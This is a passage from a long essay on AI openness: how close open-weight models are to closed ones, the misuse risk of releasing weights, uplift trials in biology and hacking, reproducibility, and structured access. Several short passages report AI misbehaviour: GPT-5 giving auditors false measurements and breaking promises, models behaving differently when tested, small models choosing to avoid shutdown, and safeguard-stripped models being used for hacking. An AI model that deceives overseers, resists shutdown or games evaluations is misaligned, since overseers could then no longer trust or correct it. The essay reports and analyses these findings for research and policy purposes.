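These figures probably make the open models look closer than they are. The comparisons count only public models, and closed labs have stronger ones they have not released. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also argues that closed models are usually more robust and more useful than open ones with the same score. R1, for example, was about four months behind on tests, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically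 valuable work, unlike Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The lag measures how long ago the leader passed a given point, which, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, does not tell you how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position.

Even so, a few months is much less than the two years between GPT-3 and the first comparable weights. Cottier's finding is therefore a weaker guide to the present, because open weights arrived too late to matter in the cases he studied. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model that would have been among the best in the world in the summer of 2026.

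The leading American labs have published less since 2023, but their lead over open models has stayed short. Their secrecy may still have slowed the open labs, which might have drawn level if OpenAI and Google had kept publishing their methods. Distillation may also have given the open labs what they used to get from papers. Epoch AI suspects that the gap has stayed steady mainly because the difference in computing power has too.

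### How Cottier's forecasts have fared

Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would be more closed on average in every following year than in 2022. This looks right, given OpenAI's sparse report on GPT-4 and DeepMind's reported embargo on strategic papers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an exception, because it released no comparable weights in 2022. Cottier was also 65% confident that Google would publish less of its best language models. Google has since withheld the weights of its leading Gemini models while releasing smaller models under the name Gemma.

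Developers that release weights have also become selective about what else they publish. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none described the training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

He also expected a countermovement. He thought it 70% likely that, for five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread what it built. That period ends in late 2027, and so far open developers have stayed within months of the best models.

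Cottier was less right about the reason. He had in mind a rich company, such as Meta, that sympathized with researchers who had no access to the best models. Meta did fill that role for a while, but then decided to keep its most powerful models closed. Most of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies that want users and are short of chips. Baidu gave DeepSeek's success as a reason for opening its ERNIE 4.5 model, so it was reacting to an open competitor, not to closed ones. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps its best ones closed.

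Cottier thought it more likely than not that the countermovement would fade after five years, either because the leaders got too far ahead or because the remaining open developers came to see release as too dangerous. The leaders have not pulled that far ahead, but Meta's change of policy, which it attributed partly to safety, is an early sign that open developers are coming to see release as too dangerous.

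### What nobody has measured well

No study has compared similar teams with and without an artifact. R1's weights, paper and hosted service became available at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to what followed. *DAPO* comes closest to an experiment. It describes a competent team that worked from the R1 paper and fell 17 points short, though this may be partly because the team missed things that DeepSeek had not hidden.

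Researchers could run a cleaner test fairly cheaply on small models by giving some teams a paper, others the paper and code, and a third group the data as well, then recording how long each team takes to match the original model. The results might not carry over to frontier training, where computing power and experienced engineers matter more, but they would replace some of the guesswork in Cottier's table.

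The labs know best which rival papers saved them time and what their departing staff took with them, but they have little reason to disclose it. Anthropic redacted evidence from an outside review of its research for fear of speeding up rivals, which suggests that it considers such details highly valuable but doesn't show how valuable they are.

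## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

The artifacts that help a rival lab catch up may also help both criminals and the people trying to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to compare these two effects in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written soon after the argument over GPT-2. Their comparison covers only security, so it can't settle by itself whether to publish. A result that helps attackers a little more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its benefits to science or medicine.

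### What each side gains

Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers, or if they cannot use it. Applying the research in some papers takes years of training and expensive equipment, while using a finished tool may take almost none of either. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the work but could not have produced it.

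Which attackers benefit most from publication depends on what is published. As with rival labs, ideas help strong teams most, code helps weaker ones, and weights are worth most to people who cannot pay for training. If a lab releases the weights of a bug-finding model, a state hacking agency may already have something similar, but a small criminal group gets a tool it could not have afforded to build.

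Defenders also gain little from knowledge they cannot use or already had, such as a warning about an obvious danger. How much they gain also depends on how many people start work on a defense after publication, whether an effective defense is possible, and how quickly and cheaply it can spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the argument, which Lipton made about GPT-2, that others will soon publish the same thing anyway. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is the right question for designing a norm, but it is harder for a lab acting alone to accept, because the lab may give up the benefits of publishing without preventing any harm.

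### Why software flaws are a special case

Much of the case for publishing risky AI research comes from computer security, where coordinated disclosure of flaws is routine and usually helps defenders. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the disclosure, since there are always more flaws in software to find.

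AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in 2019. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped build the Brown replica of GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, a much shorter delay than OpenAI's. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticized OpenAI's delay, saying such models were not dangerous. When he released his team's model, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that researchers needed access to guard against them.

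The analogy fails when nobody can issue a patch. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace lock systems in buildings all over the world. Many misuses of AI resemble the lock problem. In 2019, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is too useful to give up and can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

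Even in software, some fixes spread slowly. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security specialist who worries most about cameras, door controls and heating systems, which their owners rarely patch. AI may also give attackers a head start. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Chmura (2026) expected it to shorten the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is first used in an attack (*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

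Anthropic withheld that model from commercial release and offered it for defensive work through a program called Project Glasswing, which is roughly coordinated disclosure for a whole model. Z.ai tried a shorter version in August, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to patch a web browser, but not to replace a factory's controllers.

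### A text detector and a biology model

Suppose one lab is deciding whether to release a program that recognizes machine-written text, and another has a model that gives good advice on laboratory work with viruses.

| Factor | Text detector | Biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Well-funded groups could | State programs have their own experts, but few others do |
| Who could use it? | Almost anyone | People with some training and a laboratory |
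| Could defenders get it anyway? | Large platforms could, small websites could not | Established laboratories could, through a controlled service |
| Is there a good defense? | Partly, but false alarms limit it | Only against some viruses |
| How does the defense spread? | Each website can switch it on | Health services must reach people one by one |

A propagandist can also use the detector, by running text through it and posting only what it misses. GROVER's developers found that text their detector had missed was harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many such examples. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making a detector freely available. The lab could publish the paper and let websites submit text to a service that limits how much each user can test. That would preserve most of the benefit, and a mistake would not be catastrophic.

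The balance is worse for the biology model. Knowing how to make a virus is not enough to make a vaccine, and there was still no HIV vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. The possible harm is also far greater. The case for releasing the weights would therefore need to be much stronger than the case for releasing the detector. How much stronger depends on how many people are in the Goldilocks zone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

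### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wanted to replace general warnings about open-weight models with a comparison. Their definition of marginal risk counts only intentional misuse, and it compares open-weight models with closed ones as well as with existing technology such as web search. Their assessment has six steps:

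1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. In their own two examples, they rated the marginal risk of automated bug-finding as low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They rated the marginal risk of fake sexual images as considerable, because anyone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop, and ignore any safeguards the developer added.

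The November 2026 release of Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters, is a good test of the method because its developer, Reflection AI, explicitly relied on marginal risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers several threats, most carefully biological weapons. The threat it examined most directly was a novice trying to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. For existing risk, Reflection pointed to open models already available to download, especially Kimi K3. It cited "real-world barriers to misuse that lie outside the model" as existing defenses.

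Reflection then looked for evidence that Beam added anything. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, but four others scored within a point of it. A score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert. Reflection also gave 20 people without a science education five hours to write a plan, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user earned 56 of that group's 66 points.

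Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is too weak to support that. No group worked with only a search engine, so the trial can't show what either model added. With ten people per group, it could also easily miss a model that helps one user in twenty. It somewhat better supports the narrower claim that Beam adds little beyond what Kimi K3 already provides, although Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant.

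Beam refused 63% of a set of requests related to catastrophic biological harm, the second-highest rate among the 13 models, but users can train the refusals away. Reflection acknowledged remaining uncertainties, including that it did no laboratory work and studied only one virus. It rated the risk "Limited", meaning that Beam did not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models, however dangerous those models already are.

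### A series of small increases

Comparing each model only with the last, as with the staged release of GPT-2, can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth of its previous value, too little for a small trial to detect. After ten releases, the chance would be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* called this the "boiling frog" problem in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the warning.

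The 2025 edition also replied that defenses can improve along with the models, so the added risk may stay low even as the models become more capable. Defenders of marginal risk can also point out that people would still have had their copies of Kimi K3 if Beam had been withheld, so legitimate users would have lost a useful model with almost no gain in security.

This reply works for a single decision about a model like Beam, but it fails as a rule for the whole field. Developers with similar models could each truthfully cite the others, so none would have a reason to stop. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical biology knowledge, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and two Chinese open models did about as well.

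Developers could keep the comparison and add a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with a search engine and no AI, so that the total increase would be visible even if no single step looked large. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It reserves the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models. Few models would undergo those checks, since open models are usually months behind closed ones.

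### What trials with novices have found

Several trials have used such a baseline. The largest in a real laboratory is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, spent up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading language models with the companies' safety filters switched off.

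The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of 76 without. People with models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further at nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

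The effect is larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it did not help on one set of long virology problems. The contrast suggests that laboratory skill was still a barrier in 2025, but it may not remain one. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully.

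In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that Amazon was evaluating before release helped people plan attacks. For most types of weapon, they recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject, so their participants were closer to the Goldilocks zone than Reflection's were. Experts graded plans written with and without the model. Some of the model's instructions were as good as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

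Together these trials make it unlikely that the models of 2025 turned many novices into capable attackers. They are much weaker evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026, or about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from the models in growing cells, but almost all their participants were beginners. The trials also compared using AI with not using it, which is different from measuring the effect of publishing weights. That effect is smaller if attackers can get the same help from a closed model, and nobody has measured how often they can.

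### Hacking with open models

Evidence about hacking has changed more since 2024. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That advantage now lasts a few months. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, found that this open model's hacking abilities in June matched those of a closed Anthropic model released in February.

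Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models. Refusals hardly hindered the testers, who tried again when DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined a task. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests probably overstate what the models could do against a well-guarded company.

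According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that defenders such as small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have these tools too, not only the customers a closed lab selects. This is a more convincing version of the July 2026 letter's claim that openness favors defenders, because it identifies defenders who would otherwise go without. But they may not gain as much as Z.ai suggests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. Skilled attackers presumably can too, so the release would matter most to less skilled attackers and defenders.

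How quickly people install patches may decide whether an attack succeeds. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts (reported in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Keeping a browser up to date protects people from most such attacks, but those who don't update now face attackers who no longer need to know how to write one. I have seen no count of the flaws that defenders fixed with open models, which would be the obvious comparison.

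### Tracing misuse to open weights

The clearest harm from open weights is still fake sexual imagery. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real incidents, and in June 2026 the news site Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making such images of senior US political figures.

For hacking, there is plenty of evidence that dangerous models are available, but little about who uses them. In July, Stokel-Walker, also writing for Transformer, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking but left others up. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards said that an unrestricted model is not necessarily for criminals, and people who test security for a living do also want models that don't refuse.

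Some of the best-documented attacks involved a closed model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two Anthropic reports about hackers who used Claude to carry out much of their work, including a spying campaign. Anthropic could investigate because it ran the service. If the hackers had run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, its developer, Z.ai, would have had no record of it. The lack of similar reports about open models is therefore weak evidence that criminals avoid them, and Saxe considers this private use the greater threat.

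Attackers can also use someone else's models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over poorly protected models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Neither the developer nor the owner chose to give the attacker access here.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Better records would help. Investigators who recover an attacker's tools could report which model the attacker used, and companies that host large open models could publish how many customers they ban, as some closed labs already do.

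## What is lost when code, training details and weights are withheld?

An assessment of marginal risk estimates the harm that a release would add. It omits the benefits lost when the work is withheld from people who would have used it well. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody reports the error that an outsider would have found or the experiment that a student could not run.

### Checking published results

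Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, led a team that tried to measure how much harder it is to check a result without the code. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024), the team took the ten most-cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 papers needed data or hardware the team could not get. The team spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, without asking the original authors for help.

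| What the original authors shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The team therefore reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data at least partly, but only 33% of those with data alone.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. If one more of the seven papers had failed, the 86% would have been 71%. Even if sharing code made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The standard for success was also generous, since a paper counted if the team matched any of its experiments. For one paper with shared code, the team finished only one of ten experiments. Authors who share their code may also be more careful than those who don't, which could explain some of the gap.

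Three of the data-only papers gave no result because the 40-hour limit ran out, so the study partly measures how long checking takes. Gundersen and colleagues compare their work with a 2019 project by Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The rate rose to 84% after Raff contacted the authors. So a patient expert can often reproduce a paper without the code, especially if the authors answer questions, but a lab that withholds code to protect its lead is unlikely to answer a rival's questions.

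The study weakens one common excuse for keeping code private, that the code is a mess. Poorly documented or incomplete code was still good enough. Vague descriptions of data did more damage. The team failed in all five cases where the online dataset differed from the one in the paper, and in all four where the authors had not explained how they split the data between training and testing.

All these papers are at least ten years old. Few people could afford to retrain a frontier model, even with perfect code. Testing a finished model is much easier, so for large models, the weights are more useful than the code for checking results.

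Geospatial models learn from satellite images, and other researchers adapt them to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* and found that 39% released no weights. About half of those (19% of all the papers) came with public code, so a reader who wanted the model would have to train it again.

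They also found 252 cases in which two or more papers reported a score for the same model on the same test, apparently using the same method. In most cases the scores agreed closely, with a median gap of 0.1 points, but in 47 they differed by at least 5 points, and in 18 by at least 10. One paper gave a model called CROMA a score of 30.1 for mapping cashew plantations, and another gave it 62.2.

Missing weights explain only part of this. The field used 401 different tests, and small changes in procedure can change a score a lot. Corley and colleagues also suspect that some papers copied scores from earlier ones without checking that the conditions matched. Public weights let a third team rerun the model and find out which score is right, though they don't prevent these problems. Without the weights, a later paper can only repeat the developer's number. Corley and colleagues accept that a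 closed model can still be useful to researchers, and ask developers who can't release weights to explain why.

The largest disagreement, 45.2 points, concerned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that people could use only as a service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains why results from such services are hard to repeat. The company can change the model without notice. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now gone, so nobody can repeat the comparison. The company may also add hidden instructions to each prompt or filter the answers, in which case a researcher can't tell whether a result comes from the model or from the software around it.

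A company could solve much of this without publishing weights by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping old versions running, and offering the model without the extra software. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that guaranteed access to fixed versions.

Delaying the release of weights hinders researchers much less than never releasing them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks. The company discloses on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, that it replaced some of the automatic cheating checks in its tests with inspection by a language model, because the original checks rejected valid solutions. That may be reasonable, and anyone with the hardware can now rerun the tests with the original checks. But they can't search the training data for the test questions, because Z.ai has not disclosed the data specific to this model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity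 Gains* points out.

### Research that a paid service cannot support

How much access a researcher needs depends on the question. The table adapts the scheme of Michaelov and colleagues.

| Question | Paid service | Weights | Weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any AI do this task? | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Is this AI-written proof correct? | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Which of two models is better? | Only if the versions stay fixed and nothing else interferes | Enough | Enough |
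| What happens inside the model when it answers? | Not enough | Often enough | Enough |
| Which training data caused this behavior? | Not enough | Rarely enough | Enough, with computers to retrain |

For the first two questions, withholding the model costs science little, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed.

Even some simple tests of a language model require its weights. Suppose a story says that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher might want to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water" as the next word. With the weights, the researcher can compute both probabilities. A chat service shows only the word the model picked. Asking the model to choose between the two words is a different test, because the result also depends on how well it answers questions.

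Some safety research also alters the model's internal workings. Safety tests can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies this in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers examined the models' *activations*, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text, in ordinary conversations and during tests. They found a direction in these numbers associated with being tested, then shifted the activations along it by replacing each activation *a* with *a* + α*c*, where *c* is the direction scaled to a typical activation's size. A positive α pushes the model toward treating the situation as a test, and a negative α pushes it away.

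No ordinary paid service lets a customer do this. The researchers did use a closed model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether the other models mentioned being tested, and a paid service is enough for that.

For other safety questions, even the weights are not enough. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. This required controlling *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data, then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown.

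The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, about 1% of the text, lowered it to 9%. Some of the difference survived later training. When the finished models also had a prompt asking for good behavior, the rates were 34% for ordinary text and 9% with the added documents.

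Tice and colleagues could do this because other groups had published the materials they needed, including a large collection of web text and data for the later training stages. Each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which costs roughly $40,000 at $2 an hour. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the effect in a frontier model could be quite different, and only the frontier labs can test that.

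Work on making open weights safer also needs control over the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which researchers removed text about biological hazards before training. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous material through fine-tuning as models whose only safeguards were added after pretraining.

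### Weights without the data

Researchers who have a model's weights but not its data can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound experiment. In 2025 several teams reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics when reinforcement learning rewarded their answers at random. This was surprising because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. The same training did little or nothing for Meta's Llama 3.1.

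Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen MATH-500, a popular test. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5 reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama did so for 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards improved it steadily.

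This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized test problems, but it doesn't fully settle why random rewards helped. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that contamination is a real concern and offers another explanation, that unusual training methods work when a model is already good at the kind of task. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports similar but weaker signs of memorization in the later Qwen3-8B. If Alibaba published the training data, anyone could look for the test problems in it. Finding them wouldn't prove that they caused the improvement, but researchers would know which problems to exclude before repeating the experiment.

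Partly for this reason, the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything about its Olmo models. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the weights, the training data, the code for data preparation, training and testing, the training logs, and intermediate copies of the model. The release included a version for studying reinforcement learning, with training problems checked against the earlier data. Training the main 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on up to 1,024 H100s, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. An extended version came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size.

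Outsiders soon found a mistake in Olmo's training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. One of the training sets contained at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic test the Olmo team had used to report its results. The team has since fixed this. For every question in one programming test and 76% of those in another, the researchers also found differently worded problems with essentially the same solution. Standard filters caught few of these problems, and the best single method removed 6.5%.

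Spiesberger and colleagues worried that readers would think Olmo was unusually contaminated, when it was only unusually easy to inspect. A lab that publishes its data can lose credibility over an error that a secretive competitor may also have made. This gives every lab a reason to withhold, and one lab can't remove that reason by being more honest.

The intermediate copies of Olmo have uses that its developers may not have had in mind. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares language models with human brain activity. The researchers chose the earlier OLMo-2 because they could follow its training through ten stages, from one billion to about four trillion tokens. With only the final weights, they could not have studied how the match with the brain changed as the model learned grammar.

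A few completely open models may be enough to answer general questions about how training works, even if the frontier labs keep theirs closed. The case for relying on them is weaker for questions about the models that most people use. Olmo 3's largest version has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and some dangerous behavior may appear only in much more capable models.

The labs reply that they study those models themselves and invite some outsiders to help. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes tests that Apollo Research, a safety organization, ran before GPT-5's release. The model sometimes submitted false measurements to auditors or broke explicit promises, though it deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3 model. OpenAI has also published reasoning from an internal training run in which a model speculated about whether it was being tested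 and what would earn a reward. Outsiders could not have observed this even with the final weights, because the model was still in training.

Private access can uncover bad behavior and lets a lab's staff study things that outsiders don't see. But OpenAI chose the examples, and other teams can't search the rest of the training run for counterexamples.

### Who gets to do the research

Academic labs produced about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s but only about 10% by the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper counts a model as large if it was in the top quarter of models of its time for computing used. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

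Universities lack computing power, so they depend on what companies release. After Google published the weights of its language model BERT in 2018, academics studied it so heavily that the work became known as "BERTology", and by 2021 about 3% of NeurIPS papers dealt with BERT or its relatives. The release benefited people who could never have trained such a model, but it also meant that Google's choice of what to release influenced what they studied.

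Companies also share less than academic teams do. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. About 81% of the all-academic teams published their code, and their statistical model implies about 49% for all-industry teams. As more of the important work moves to companies, more of it will stay private unless companies start to share more.

Secrecy affects researchers' careers too. Papers show universities and other employers what someone can do, so a researcher whose best work is secret may find it harder to leave. Companies have some reason to allow publication, because a good publication record helps them recruit. But staff who need their employer's permission to publish will find it hard to criticize its products. One Google researcher reportedly lost their job over a paper on the risks of large language models. Academics can be more independent critics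 if they have code, training details or weights to examine.

Computing power would still divide the field if every lab published everything, which is the strongest objection to blaming secrecy for the divide. A student with the full training procedure for a frontier model couldn't run it. Public computing centers would help more than publication, and Besiroglu and colleagues recommend them, especially for safety research and other work that companies neglect. But computers and weights are more useful together. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, for example, gives researchers free access to the internal states of large models, but can do so only when the weights are available.

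The field is also less concentrated than American companies' spending would suggest. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* remarks that these companies have a commanding lead in resources but can't seem to pull away from Chinese labs. This is partly an argument for open weights, since Chinese labs have made many of their best models available to everyone, but researchers still depend on a few firms. A university that builds its research on GLM can keep the current version forever, but it has no say in whether Z.ai releases the next one.

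Open weights give power to people who would misuse it as well as to students and small companies. Anyone who thinks a few careful companies are safer than thousands of unknown users will see some concentration of power as worth having. Whether they are right depends on how careful those companies are, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

### Systems already in use

People can be affected by a closed model without choosing to use it. Suppose a hospital pays for a hosted model that suggests diagnoses. Its doctors would want to know how confident the model is in each suggestion. Most methods for estimating this rely on the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, and many services don't reveal them. The doctors can prompt the model for a confidence score, but that score may not match those probabilities. They also can't be certain that the results of a trial they ran in March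 still apply in June, because the provider may have changed the model.

A regulator investigating a wrong diagnosis would want to know which version of the model produced it, what hidden instructions that version had, and whether a filter changed the answer. White and colleagues complain that developers disclose little about whether they alter, filter or replace users' prompts and the model's answers.

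The regulator could not learn any of this from published weights, because the instructions and filters are separate from the model. Investigators have to test the service itself to learn how it treats the public, and they need a record of what the company changed and when. Much of that record would be of little use to a rival or an attacker, so the usual reasons for secrecy are weaker for it. Exact filter rules are an exception, since they could help someone get around the filter.

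Companies often reply that they publish summaries of their data, tests and safeguards. These help, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index found companies especially opaque about training data and about how people use their models. An honest summary can also be wrong. The Olmo team had filtered its data to remove test questions, but some remained, and outsiders found them only because they could search the data themselves.

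A regulator can demand information in confidence, so it could inspect the training data or the full record of changes without giving them to competitors or criminals. It could answer most of its questions this way if it had staff who understood the material, which is a serious condition. Citizens would still have to take the regulator's word for what it found, much as patients do with medicines whose makers keep their manufacturing methods secret.

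## How can withheld work still be checked and used by outsiders?

A regulator needs legal powers to inspect a lab's work in confidence. Labs have also made voluntary arrangements that give outsiders limited access. Unlike a staged release such as GPT-2's, these arrangements need not end in a full public release.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What stays hidden | Who decides | Where it fails |
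|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Use of the model | Weights and training procedure | The lab | The lab can change or end the service, and customers can distill the model |
| Tiered access | Sensitive details, if approved | The same details, from everyone else | A custodian or the lab | Approval may be slow or unfair, and recipients can leak |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluators' conclusions | Much of the evidence | The lab, within limits set by contract | Readers have to trust the evaluators |
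| Checkable results | A result and the proof of it | The model that found it | The lab | Few claims come with all their evidence |

### Using a model without holding its weights

Toby Shevlane (2022) made the case for the first arrangement in *Structured Access*. He pointed out that AI software is a tool as well as a piece of information, so people can use it without receiving a copy. The developer has to restrict what users do with the system and stop them from evading the restrictions by modifying the system or working out how it is built. Both are easier when the model runs on the developer's computers.

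The best-known early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering access to as a paid service in June 2020. It said that the income would support its research, that few small companies could run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. Only the last reason concerns safety. Developers had to join a waiting list until November 2021, and OpenAI reviewed their products before launch.

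The GPT-3 service also showed developers the probabilities of the most likely next words, which many later services hide. A lab can therefore show outsiders more than a model's text without releasing the weights. It could also run an outsider's experiment on the model's internal states and send back the results. Each kind of access would support more research but also make the model slightly easier to copy.

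By 2026 labs were using structured access to offer different abilities to different people. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Checking who the customer is makes sense because attackers and defenders make much the same requests.

Choosing whom to trust with access is difficult. A large bank can easily prove its identity and sign a contract, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for the work. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that privileged access for researchers could similarly deepen existing inequalities. They recommended common rules for granting access across AI systems, and suggested that the National AI Research Resource, a US program that supplies researchers with computing power, could set them.

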